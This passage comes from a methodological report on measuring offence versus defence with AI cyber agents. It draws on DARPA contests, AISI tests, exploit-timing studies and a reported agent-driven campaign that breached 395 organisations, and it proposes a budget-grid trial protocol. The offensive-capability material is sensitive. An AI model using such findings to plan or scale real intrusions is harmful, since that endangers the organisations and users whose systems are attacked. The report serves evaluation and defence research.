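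If the attackers and defenders work on separate copies, an assessor needs only four sets of runs, two for each role, and can fill in the table by subtraction. In a live match each cell needs its own runs, because a patch can stop an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Both sides also need the same flaws, the same scaffold and a token cap large enough for a side without the report. If the cap is too small, it will mostly cut off the agents that have to search for the flaw, and the report will look more valuable than it is.

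### AISI's search of its own cloud

An owner may have advantages besides a bug report. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for faults in a test copy of AISI's research platform, in which a model found a five-step attack for less than £150. AISI engineers tried three methods, each with a different kind of inside access.

In one method, a coding agent read the private source code as a security reviewer. This method was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were wrong or exaggerated. Some described choices the engineers had made deliberately, and others described faults that another part of the system already blocked. Only experienced engineers who knew the platform could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time overall.

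In another, an agent started with the access of an ordinary researcher and tried to reach data that researchers should not see. In the third, a security researcher directed the model, approved each action and followed the best leads by hand. Both methods uncovered the misconfiguration behind the five-step attack, which let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without any action by the victims. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

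Access to the running system thus seems to have helped more than the source code, the reverse of their order in the table of steps. An agent with a running system can test whether an attack works instead of guessing from the code. But the methods also differed in human effort, and AISI reports no run in which the agent started outside with only an address, so the exercise doesn't show how much inside access added.

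A thief with a researcher's password would have had the same starting access as the agents, but much of the owner's advantage came from other things. The test copy held no real data, so the agents could be aggressive without harming anyone. An intruder on the live system would have had to worry about AISI's more advanced monitor, which flagged repeated attempts to take over credentials. The engineers could also say which reports mattered and fix the faults at once.

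### Equal information or the owner's natural lead?

The main argument for giving both sides equal information is that the result then reflects the difference between attacking and defending. This matters most to someone who wants to know what a new model does for attackers and defenders in general, such as a company deciding whether to release it. Equal information is also realistic for open-source software, since attackers can read the code as easily as its maintainers can. Even a privately reported flaw doesn't stay secret for long, because the patch shows attackers where it was. Many security engineers would add that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows how the system works.

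The opposing argument is that owners do know more than attackers. They have passwords, design documents and colleagues who remember why the system looks the way it does, and researchers who find a flaw usually tell the owner before the public. A trial that removes all these advantages measures a contest that rarely happens, and will probably underestimate how well owners can defend their systems. It also can't show whether warning owners first works, because the purpose of the warning is to give them a lead.

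The weakness of this second argument is that "the defender" is often more than one organisation. The maker of a hospital's software has the source code and receives the bug reports but can't access the hospital's network, while the hospital has the passwords but can't read the code. A trial that gives one agent all of this treats the two organisations as one, and leaves out the delay between the maker's repair and the hospital's installation of it.

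The right design depends on whose defence the assessor wants to measure, and running both costs little more than running one. The owner may also learn of the flaw before the attacker does. An assessor could give both sides the report, but let the defender have it an hour, a day or a week earlier, and record how the attacker's success falls as the lead grows. This would show how long a head start the owner needs. Neither BountyBench nor EVMbench can show this, because they test attackers and defenders separately.

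## DARPA's contests: one budget per team, divided by the team itself

BountyBench and EVMbench set what attackers and defenders each received. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, ran two contests that left much of this decision to the competitors. Each team built an automated system that had to find and repair flaws. Every team had the same total budget and could divide it between the two jobs as it liked. In the Hack The Box matches, by contrast, each role had its own agent and a fixed 15 minutes.

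### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, seven automated systems attacked each other's software in Las Vegas with no human help. Each ran on its own rack of 64 computers, each with two 2.5 GHz Intel processors, according to the supplier, Advanced HPC. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) set rounds of about 270 seconds. Lunge Technology's contest archive, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours.

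The organisers released 82 small network programs over the day, each with at least one planted flaw, and every team ran its own copy. In any round, a team could submit attacks on its rivals' copies, a repaired version of its own copy, or a rule for filtering network traffic. For each program in each round, a team scored

points = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

In *House Rules* (2018), Price, Zhivich and colleagues explain the scoring formula they designed. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair made the program slower, larger or less functional. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the team's copy that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals the team broke into. A team that replaced a program scored nothing for it for one round, because downtime is costly in real life. Its rivals could also download the new version and study it.

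These rules determined what a team gained or lost from each use of its hardware. A program that nobody had broken into earned 200 points a round, or more if the team was attacking rivals' copies. Replacing it with a repaired version lost the team one round's points, while a rival's break-in halved the points for each round it lasted. Repairing a program in advance therefore raised a team's score only if it prevented more than two rounds of break-ins. Teams lost no points for attacking and could launch up to ten attacks per round at each rival's copy.

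### How the winner divided its effort

Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points, against 262,036 for the runner-up. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), by ForAllSecure's chief executive, describes its method. Mayhem shifted computing power towards programs in which it kept finding flaws. For defence, it prepared several repaired versions of a program and measured how well each worked. If a repair raised the program's resource use by 5% or more, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it detected a likely attack.

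Brumley gives no figures for the share of hardware that went to each job, but the results show that Mayhem repaired very little. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that Mayhem broke into 11 programs and replaced only 10 of its own.

Mayhem also won without using most of the available time. The blogger fuzyll (2016) estimated from the round-by-round data that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 and come third. Mayhem's lead over such a system was about 11,700 points after 30 rounds and about 11,500 at the end, 66 rounds later. A fault put Mayhem out of action for many of those 66 rounds.

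Doing nothing scored so well because a team lost points for a flaw only if a rival exploited it, and rivals exploited flaws in just 20 of the 82 programs. The estimate assumes that any attack that worked on one team would also have worked on the idle system, and that no team held attacks back.

Shellphish's system captured the most flags and lost flags on the fewest programs, yet it came third. The team had expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, so its system repaired nearly all of them once, in advance, and lost about 17,000 points to the downtime. The team recalculated the scores and found that its system would have come second if it had never repaired anything, and first if it had repaired each program only after launching its own attack on it. The hardware and technical skill are the same in all three versions, so the difference in rank comes from whether and when the system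 made repairs.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In DARPA's second contest, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams' systems used large language models on real open-source software written in C and Java. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, which lasted about 143 hours in the summer of 2025, and Team Atlanta won. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for commercial language models. A system had 6 hours for a task on a recent code change and 12 hours for a task on a program's full code, with up to eight tasks open at once.

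According to *SoK*, a study of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a team earned 1 to 2 points for proving a flaw with an input that made the program crash or misbehave, 3 to 6 for a correct patch, and up to 1 for judging whether a code scanner's warning was right. Linking a flaw's proof, patch and warning correctly earned up to 7 points, and linking them wrongly could lose a team up to 7. Late answers earned less, and a team with many wrong answers on a task lost part of its points for that task.

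According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and a patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA's results announcement gives higher shares, 86% found and 68% patched. These match 54 and 43 out of 63, which is the number of planted flaws that Zhang, Park and colleagues count.

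Experts also checked the patches by hand. Such checks made a large difference in later laboratory tests, in which Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code a proof of each flaw and asked for a patch. Of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check, 20 were wrong. Most trials score defenders only with automatic tests, and may overstate defence by a similar amount.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task, where a task is a proof, a patch, a judged warning or a correct link. Total spending of $359,000 implies about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of flaws. The count must include the same flaw found by several teams, and it may include repeated proofs, since one team submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 and found 43 planted flaws, or about $2,400 per flaw, including all its patches. That figure is probably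 a better guide to what a software owner would pay.

### How much of the budget the teams used

The table uses the spending figures from Kim and colleagues.

| Team | Cloud (limit $85,000) | Models (limit $50,000) | Share of total used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | 77% | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | 29% | 219.4 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | 24% | 210.7 |
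| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | 56% | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | 43% | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | 29% | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $700 | 6% | 9.6 |

No team reached either limit. Together they spent 38% of their allowance and less than a quarter of the model money, so the dollar caps explain little of the result. Faults caused some of the low spending. Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly, and Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory early. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large project, the network analyser Wireshark, filled their disks.

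Trail of Bits (2025) calls language models "money well-spent", since the top two teams spent the most on them. Ranking the teams by model spending gives the final ranking, except that Theori and Fuzzing Brain swap places. But a system that crashes stops both spending and scoring, so the rankings would match this closely even if extra model calls helped very little. The order is different for points per dollar, with Theori earning 6.6 points per $1,000 and Team Atlanta 3.8.

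### Why let the teams choose the split?

In the web server example, the assessor's choice of ten minutes for each side determined the result. A shared budget avoids this, since a team that finds repair quick can spend the rest of its money on attack. How a team divides its budget is also evidence of where it expects money to help, because competitors with millions of dollars in prizes at stake have good reason to spend it there.

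Team Atlanta planned to spend 74% of its model budget on finding flaws, 25% on patching them and 1% on judging warnings. Patches scored more than proofs, earning the team 171 points against 80. The team still budgeted three times as much for finding flaws as for patching them, because its system patched only flaws that it had already proved. It thus judged that finding a flaw takes about three times as much model spending as repairing it, which is close to BountyBench's fourfold gap between what owners paid for a report and for a repair. These shares were planned, however, and the team spent only 59% of the budget.

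Teams were not completely free to divide the budget, because DARPA had already split it between cloud computing and commercial models. They could, however, use cloud money to run models of their own, as Team Atlanta did for patching. Teams' resources for preparation also differed. During development, teams could exceed their free model credits if they paid the difference. In 2016, one finalist had two members, while Shellphish had between 10 and 13, each of whom spent about three months on the final.

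### The scoring decides the best split

A sensible team divides its budget to earn points, so its split depends on what the organisers pay for as well as on how hard each job is. Suppose attack earns a × ln(x) points from a budget of x, and repair earns b × ln(y) from a budget of y. This is the kind of slow growth that AISI found when it gave attackers more tokens. If the total is fixed, the best share for attack is

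a / (a + b)

When a and b are equal, attack gets half the budget. If the organisers then triple the points for repair, attack's share drops to a quarter, although neither job has become harder.

The Cyber Grand Challenge came close to testing this. In the qualifying round, the organisers ran their own attacks on every submission, and a system that returned the flawed program unchanged scored zero. In the final, only rivals attacked, and a system that did the same would have placed third. Price and colleagues conclude that attacks by the organisers in the final might have given teams more reason to defend their programs. Mayhem's reluctance to repair is therefore better evidence about the scoring formula than about the value of patching.

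Real attackers and defenders face different payoffs from those in the contest. Losing patient records doesn't affect a hospital the way losing half a round's points affects a team, and a criminal who attacks ten times every five minutes risks getting caught.

### Equal totals compare teams, not roles

Both contests were good at ranking teams under one set of rules, but neither ran the same system as an attacker only and then as a defender only, so neither can show which job is easier. Zhang, Park and colleagues also doubt that the scores rank the teams by technical skill, because a low score could mean that a team's method was weak or just that its system crashed. In their laboratory tests, ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program altered inputs until it fails, found 34 of the 63 flaws. They estimate that a system that reliably did only fuzzing and simple patching would have finished in the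 top three.

Equal hardware did not give attack and defence equal budgets in 2016 either. Each team's 64 computers faced 384 belonging to its six rivals. One attack could work against all six, while a repair protected only the team's own copy of the program. But every team had to divide its hardware between attack and defence across about 15 programs at a time, so nobody knows how many computers were attacking any one program.

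Chance differences in measurement gave some teams a slight advantage. In the first round of each program, before any team could have changed anything, Shellphish's system averaged 98.2% availability, while the luckiest team's averaged 99.9%. Shellphish calculates that swapping the two teams' luck would have made up for a 3.2% difference in score, more than the gap between second and third place.

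### No opponent in 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge had no attackers. As Kim and colleagues point out, each system worked alone on the organisers' projects and never attacked another team's system, though the organisers did test each patch against every team's proofs. Finding and repairing flaws in one's own software is entirely a defender's job. Proving that a program crashes also falls far short of breaking in, and the systems had no opponent to race against during the 45 minutes they took, on average, to produce a patch. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the contest shows what a defender can achieve with its investment, D, but has no attacker's investment, A.

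Systems in the 2016 contest faced opponents, but they predate modern language models, and the contest's programs were tiny and ran on a purpose-built operating system with seven basic functions. A contest with 2016's opponents and 2025's real software would be close to a paired trial. The organisers would need to record how much each system spent on each job and in total. In 2025, teams uploaded only selected records of their systems' activity, and Zhang, Park and colleagues often could not tell afterwards why a system had failed.

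## Setting budgets from a named threat and testing a grid of them

DARPA let its teams divide their own money, but in most paired trials the assessor sets each side's budget. The assessor can give both sides the same amount, give each side enough that more would not improve its results, or copy the budgets of a particular attacker and a particular victim. These rules suit different questions, and choosing the wrong one can determine the result before the trial starts.

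### Which rule for which question

A trial that gives both sides equal budgets shows which side wins at that particular budget. It only begins to answer whether attacking or defending is easier for a given model, as the web server example showed.

Plateau budgets are better for comparing roles because neither side loses by running out of budget. Wei and colleagues recommend something similar for tests of attackers. They ask assessors to increase the number of attempts and the length of each run until success stops rising, and to publish evidence of the plateau.

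Raising budgets until each side's performance levels off is expensive and sometimes impossible. None of the ten models that McFadyen and colleagues ran on AISI's short hacking tasks had levelled off at 50 million tokens. A side's plateau also depends on its opponent. In the ten-flaw illustration, an attacker needs about 4 units to do as well as it can against a defender with 4 units, but only about 1 unit against a defender with 0.1. The result also describes a contest in which neither side has to worry about money, which is true of few defenders.

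Setting budgets to match a named attacker and a named defender comes closest to showing who would win in the real world, which is what most readers want to know, but the result covers only that pair. For a ransomware gang attacking a district hospital, an assessor has to find out what the gang spends on each victim, how soon it strikes and what it knows, and then the equivalent for the hospital.

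Garfinkel and Dafoe's objection to relying on a single ratio also applies here. In the ten-flaw illustration, a defender with ten times the attacker's budget loses 9% of the time when its own budget is 0.1 units, 30% when it is 1 unit, and 6% when it is 4 units.

### One system to attack, hundreds to defend

The best-known argument about realistic ratios comes from *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Automated security tools used to cost almost nothing to run, so a company could run them on every machine it owned. The most capable AI tools need a lot of inference compute, so a defender's costs grow with its attack surface. A defender may be unable to afford them everywhere, while an attacker can still afford to use them on the one part it chooses to attack.

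Suppose a company has 40 units to spend, and an attacker spends 1 unit on whichever of the company's systems looks most promising. Under the ten-flaw formula, the attacker wins 11% of the time if the company has 10 systems and spends 4 units on each, 93% of the time if it has 40 systems and spends 1 unit on each, and practically always if it has 400. The company outspends the attacker by 40 to 1 in all three cases. A trial on a single system should therefore use what the defender spends on that system, not the defender's whole security budget.

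If all 400 systems run the same software, one search covers them all, so the company's full 40 units apply to each. Withers accepts that defenders can share tools and threat information in ways that secretive attackers often cannot. By Withers's figures, the price of any given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, so a defender can soon afford to run today's best model everywhere, but by then attackers may be using a better one. Withers expects the cost problem to matter most against well-funded attackers, and only if the best tools keep improving with more compute.

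### Firms that hardly defend themselves

Many organisations spend far less on security than they could afford. Murphy and Stone report from the same UK government survey that only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. These firms tend to raise their spending sharply after a successful attack. A realistic trial for them would pit a current AI attacker against an old, badly configured network with no AI defender, or with one that starts work after the first break-in.

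Murphy and Stone expect AI to expose these firms to many more attacks, because each extra attack will cost little. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* describes the attacker this implies in enough detail for an assessor to copy. It is technically skilled, wants money and has access to the best AI agents, but it has few people and none of a state's special resources. It tries to make as much as possible from many victims, so it can tolerate failing against most of them. An assessor copying it would set a small token cap per target and include a great many targets.

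The same paper argues that defenders need AI attack agents of their own. Existing defensive tools look for flaws but are poor at predicting which ones an attacker will use and how. A defender can learn this by attacking a copy of its own system. Huang and colleagues' pharmacy experiment gives this some support, since the defender did better when it had an attacker's reports. The tokens a defender uses to attack its own copy should therefore count toward its total budget. A large bank would probably have a budget for this, and a school would not.

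Attack agents built for defence could leak or end up in the wrong hands. To reduce this risk, the paper proposes keeping them inside audited cyber ranges and using what they find to train agents that can only defend.

### Head starts and slow patches

Time is easier to put figures on than money, and there are good ones from 2026.

Defenders sometimes get the best models first. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview from early April and used it to scan their own code. Attackers who rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, have to wait longer. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at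 six to seven months as of October. Defenders with early access may therefore have about half a year's lead over these attackers.

Much of that lead goes unused. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws had a known repair more than five months later.

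Compute is clearly not what limits the work. The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and Anthropic's outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Some of the rest may not need an outside review, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without one.

Users then have to install the repair. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and 107 days for others. The data end in February 2026, so they may be out of date. IT Brew's *By the numbers* cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which gives a median of 43 days for flaws on the US government's list of those already under attack. The typical organisation had 16 flaws from that list to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

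The load has grown since. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic has since merged its early-access schemes into three tiers to reach more defenders, and experts still see repair as the bottleneck (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

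In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models newly published security patches and asked them to identify and exploit the flaws they fixed. Given 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Firefox typically released a fix to users 19 days after publishing it in the source code.

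Given 21 patches for the core of Windows and no source code, the model also built eight full exploits for about $2,000 each. Microsoft's managed update service, which is probably among the faster ones, takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart on day 11.

These were laboratory tests, and a real campaign also has to find targets and avoid detection. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that did both. On 31 August, a single operator used a few hundred agents to attack a print-management program through two flaws made public four days earlier. The agents went from an empty workspace to their first real victim in under four hours. They broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The account appears in an investment firm's newsletter and draws on the security company GreyNoise.

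Poireault reports that Moody's considers high computing costs and restricted access to the best models the main limits on AI attackers for now. The print-server operator used a cheap open-weight model, so neither limit applied. Epoch AI also found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixed version shipped.

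An assessor can't run a trial for 87 days, but can build the patching delay into the target. If organisations install a patch at a constant rate and half have done so after 43 to 87 days, then 94% to 97% are still exposed on day four, when the print-server campaign began. A trial of that attack should therefore leave the flaw unpatched in about 19 runs out of 20. In those runs, the defending agent has to protect the server another way, such as by cutting it off from the internet. Some organisations patch very quickly and others never finish, so the figure is only a rough guide.

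### Are realistic ratios just guesses?

Assessors can build the result they expect into a trial through their choice of attacker and defender, and still call the budgets realistic. They can describe a well-funded gang attacking a neglected school if they expect attackers to win, or a teenager attacking a bank if they expect defenders to win. In the ten-flaw illustration, an attacker with 1 unit beats a defender with 0.1 units almost every time, and an attacker with 0.1 units beats a defender with 4 units 2% of the time.

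The evidence on money is too weak to settle such an argument. Lohn notes that published estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs vary by a factor of a million. The whole range of the illustration, from 0.1 units to 4, is only a factor of 40. It is also hard to say whose budget counts as the defender's, since an organisation may buy its antivirus software from one company and other protection from another. A school that pays a security firm to watch its network draws on a share of that firm's budget as well as its own.

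This is a strong objection to basing a trial on one ratio of dollars or tokens, but a weaker one to using evidence about time. The two median patching times, 43 and 87 days, differ by a factor of two, which hardly matters when the exploit takes four hours. The objection also applies to equal budgets, which assume a ratio of one, usually with no evidence. It seems sensible to match real-world conditions where there are good figures, as there are for patching delays and what attackers know, and to test a range of budgets where there are not, as with compute.

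### Nine cells from the ten-flaw formula

The table applies the ten-flaw formula to three attacker budgets and three defender budgets. Each cell gives the attacker's chance of winning.

| | Defender spends 0.1 | Defender spends 1 | Defender spends 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker spends 0.1** | 59% | 30% | 2% |
| **Attacker spends 1** | about 100% | 93% | 11% |
| **Attacker spends 4** | about 100% | 99% | 17% |

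An assessor who ran only the middle cell would report that attackers win 93% of the time. That is correct for those budgets, but it would overstate the attackers' win rate by 82 points for a company that spends four times as much on defence. Running only the bottom right cell would show a large advantage for defence, but attackers would win 99% of the time against a defender with a quarter of that cell's defence budget.

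The table also helps to find the crossover, the defender budget at which the two sides have an even chance. It lies between 0.1 and 1 in the top row and between 1 and 4 in the others. By the formula, it is 0.35 against the attacker with 0.1 units, 2.2 against the attacker with 1 and 2.7 against the attacker with 4. For an even contest, the defender therefore needs 3.5 times the budget of the weakest attacker, but only about two-thirds of the budget of the strongest. In a real trial the assessor would not have a formula, but could see from the grid where to add runs.

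The effect of extra money varies widely across the table. Against an attacker with 4 units, a defender who goes from 1 unit to 4 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 99% to 17%. Against a defender with 4 units, an attacker who increases spending 40-fold, from 0.1 units to 4, gains only 15 percentage points.

A grid can also show that the simple model is wrong. If the defender can never find one of the ten flaws, the attacker's chance in the middle row falls only from 97% to 67% as the defender goes from 1 unit to 4, instead of ending at 11%. Such a small drop would give an assessor reason to suspect that the defender's model lacked some ability and that a larger budget would not help much.

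### Work done before the trial

The budgets described so far cover what a side uses during the trial, which Wei and colleagues call deployment-time compute. They separate it from adaptation-time compute, which an attacker uses beforehand to improve its agent. They tested two kinds of adaptation, neither of which needed outside help. In one, they trained a model further on its own successful runs, and 33 runs were enough to improve its results on challenges it had not seen. In the other, the model repeatedly redesigned the scaffold around itself and kept the versions that scored best in practice.

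Adaptation used a lot of resources compared with retrying or rewriting instructions during the attack, so the assessor can probably leave it out when the attacker has a small budget and a target it can reset. Adaptation matters more in a paired trial, where the attacker may get only one good chance.

Preparation other than training can also happen before the clock starts. Xiao and colleagues first ran a program that reconstructs readable code from the Windows files, which took about two hours for all of them. The model then first crashed Windows after 31 minutes. They disclose the preparation time, so readers can add it back. The four hours that Ezra and Zhang report for the print-server operator's agents include the time the agents spent building their own test laboratory. If one side starts with tools and the other has to build them, giving both the same time limit hides that difference.

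An attacker can also spread the cost of preparation over many victims. If preparation costs f, each attack costs r and the attacker uses the same preparation against n targets, the cost per target is

r + f / n

Preparing the print-server exploits may have cost about $1,000, or about $2.50 for each of the 395 victims. The $1,000 is a guess, taken from Epoch AI's price for a Firefox exploit. A defender can likewise spread the cost of training an agent over all the machines it uses the agent on, and a security company can spread it over all its customers. An assessor should report the preparation cost f and the number of targets n separately, because otherwise the attacker would be charged the full $1,000 in a trial on one target.

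The budget can leave out the cost of training the original model, since neither side pays it in most real contests. It should include access to the model, because a trial in which both sides use a model that criminals won't have for six months represents a future contest. It should also include human work, such as the hours engineers spend adjusting a scaffold or the help operators give during a match.

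### A protocol

The first step is a set of pilot runs, about ten for each side, which should show roughly where progress starts and where it slows down. The attacker works on an undefended copy of the target under a very high token cap, and the experimenters record how many tokens it has used each time it makes progress. The defender works on another copy, and every few million tokens the experimenters test how many of the known weaknesses it has closed without breaking a service.

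The assessor then chooses three caps for each side, which gives a grid of nine cells. The lowest cap should be near the point where that side begins to succeed, and the highest should be near the point where its success rate levels off, or at the largest budget the assessor can run. One cell should match the named attacker and defender as closely as the evidence allows. Choosing and publishing that cell before the main runs prevents the assessor from later picking the one with the most exciting result.

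The time limit should be tested separately from the token caps. If both sides get twice as long and the attacker does better, the cause may be extra tokens or slow network scans having time to finish. Halving and doubling the time limit while keeping the token caps fixed distinguishes these explanations. The assessor should also record which limit ended each run. Kassianik and colleagues learned little from doubling a defender's dollar cap because few runs had come near the original cap.

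Defenders' power to impose delays may be another reason to treat time separately. CSET suggests in its summary of Lohn's work that defenders may gain more from AI than attackers if they use this power, for example by limiting how fast anyone can make requests. A defending agent should be free to do this, and the trial should count any inconvenience to legitimate users against it.

A trial report should state in detail what each side knows. Xiao and colleagues do this well. For Firefox, the model got the published code change, the name of the affected component, the severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. It did not get the security notice, the original report or the maintainers' test for the flaw, and it had no internet access. These details let a reader tell exactly which real attackers would have the same information.

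Even a vague hint belongs on the list. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found an exploit before a patch was public, working from little more than a rough idea of the flaw. Telling an agent that "the login page has a problem" could therefore help it a great deal. Attackers sometimes learn of a flaw before a fix exists. Ezra and Zhang report that attacks on two serious flaws in the web language PHP began 12 hours before the fix. The assessor should therefore test at least one condition in which only the attacker has information about the flaw.

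Each cell in the grid needs repeated runs. When the true success rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points with 10 runs, 18 with 30 and 10 with 100. Thirty runs are plenty to distinguish success rates of 93% and 11%, but distinguishing 11% from 17% would take more than 500 runs per cell, which is seldom worthwhile. A few runs can also hide large differences in reliability. With three runs on each Firefox patch, Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws at least once and Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11. When Xiao and colleagues made 50 runs on each patch, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws and Opus 4.8 on only one.

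The runs should cover several targets, such as three runs on each of ten machines, because thirty runs on one machine would mostly measure performance on that machine. The analysis also has to treat runs on the same machine as related, as the Hack The Box matches showed.

Finally, the assessor should swap the models' roles and run the cells of the grid in random order. If model X attacks while model Y defends, Y should also attack while X defends, or a difference between the models will look like a difference between attack and defence. If the assessor runs the small budgets first and the large ones days later, an unexplained drop like the one in Kassianik and colleagues' GPT-5.6 defence scores will look like harm from a larger budget.

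### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge the result or repeat the trial:

- the real attacker and defender that the budgets copy, with a source for each figure, or a plain statement that it is a guess
- each side's cap in tokens, dollars and minutes, its actual spending, and the share of its runs that each limit stopped
- the number of fresh starts and of submissions within a run, and whether the score is an average or the best of several
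- everything each side knew at the start, everything the assessor held back, and how well the model does from memory with no tools
- the models and their versions, the dates, the type of account and the number of refusals
- the scaffold, the tools and the number of agents running at once on each side
- training, practice, tool building and human help before and during the trial
- when each side started, and how long a patch took to have effect
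- what counted as success for each side, including whether services had to stay up
- every cell of the grid with its margin of error, and any runs left out, with the reason

Most of the trials in the earlier sections report some of this. Spending for each role is the most common omission and the easiest to fix, because the software that runs the agents already counts their tokens.

### The cost, and a cheaper version

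The estimate below assumes caps of 1 million, 10 million and 40 million tokens for each side and 30 runs per cell. It uses AISI's price for Claude Opus 4.6, $85 per 100 million tokens. Runs that finish early cost less, so the estimated costs are upper limits.

| Part of the trial | Runs | Tokens (billion) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot runs, up to 100 million tokens each | 20 | 2.0 | $1,700 |
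| Grid of nine cells | 270 | 9.2 | $7,800 |
| Half and double the time, in the three cells with equal caps | 180 | 6.1 | $5,200 |
| Three other information conditions, in the middle cell | 90 | 1.8 | $1,530 |
| Attacker with no defender, at the highest cap | 30 | 1.2 | $1,020 |
| Total | 590 | 20.3 | $17,250 |

Repeating the runs with the two models' roles swapped doubles this to 1,180 runs and, if the models have similar prices, about $34,500. With DeepSeek V4-Pro on both sides, the same tokens would cost about $480. Harder targets and stronger models cost much more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, and if each side spent that much per run, 1,180 runs would cost about $400,000.

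Staff time may well cost more than tokens at the lower end. AISI and its partner took five months to build that range, so a small team would do better to reuse existing targets, provided the models have not seen the solutions.

An assessor can test several caps with fewer runs by reusing finished ones, as Kassianik and colleagues did for their separate tasks. In a live match, this works for the attacker's cap as long as neither side knows the cap. The assessor can give the attacker 40 million tokens in every run, note when it first succeeds, and read off the results for the two lower caps. This does not work for the defender's cap. If the defender had stopped at 10 million tokens, the attacker would have faced an easier target for the rest of the match, and the assessor can't tell from the record what the attacker would have done.

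The nine cells then need only three sets of 30 runs, one for each defender cap, which cost about $4,400. Adding 30 runs against no defender and 30 in one other information condition brings the total to 150 runs and about $6,700, roughly a fifth of the full design.

With this saving, the assessor can no longer separate the effect of time from that of tokens, or the effect of the model from that of its role. The three attacker results in each column also come from the same 30 runs, so one unlucky set would distort the whole column. And success has to mean that the attacker got in at some point. If it meant still having access at the end, the replay would miscount runs in which the defender later threw the attacker out. For an assessor who can run only one trial, these drawbacks still seem much less serious than testing only one pair of budgets.
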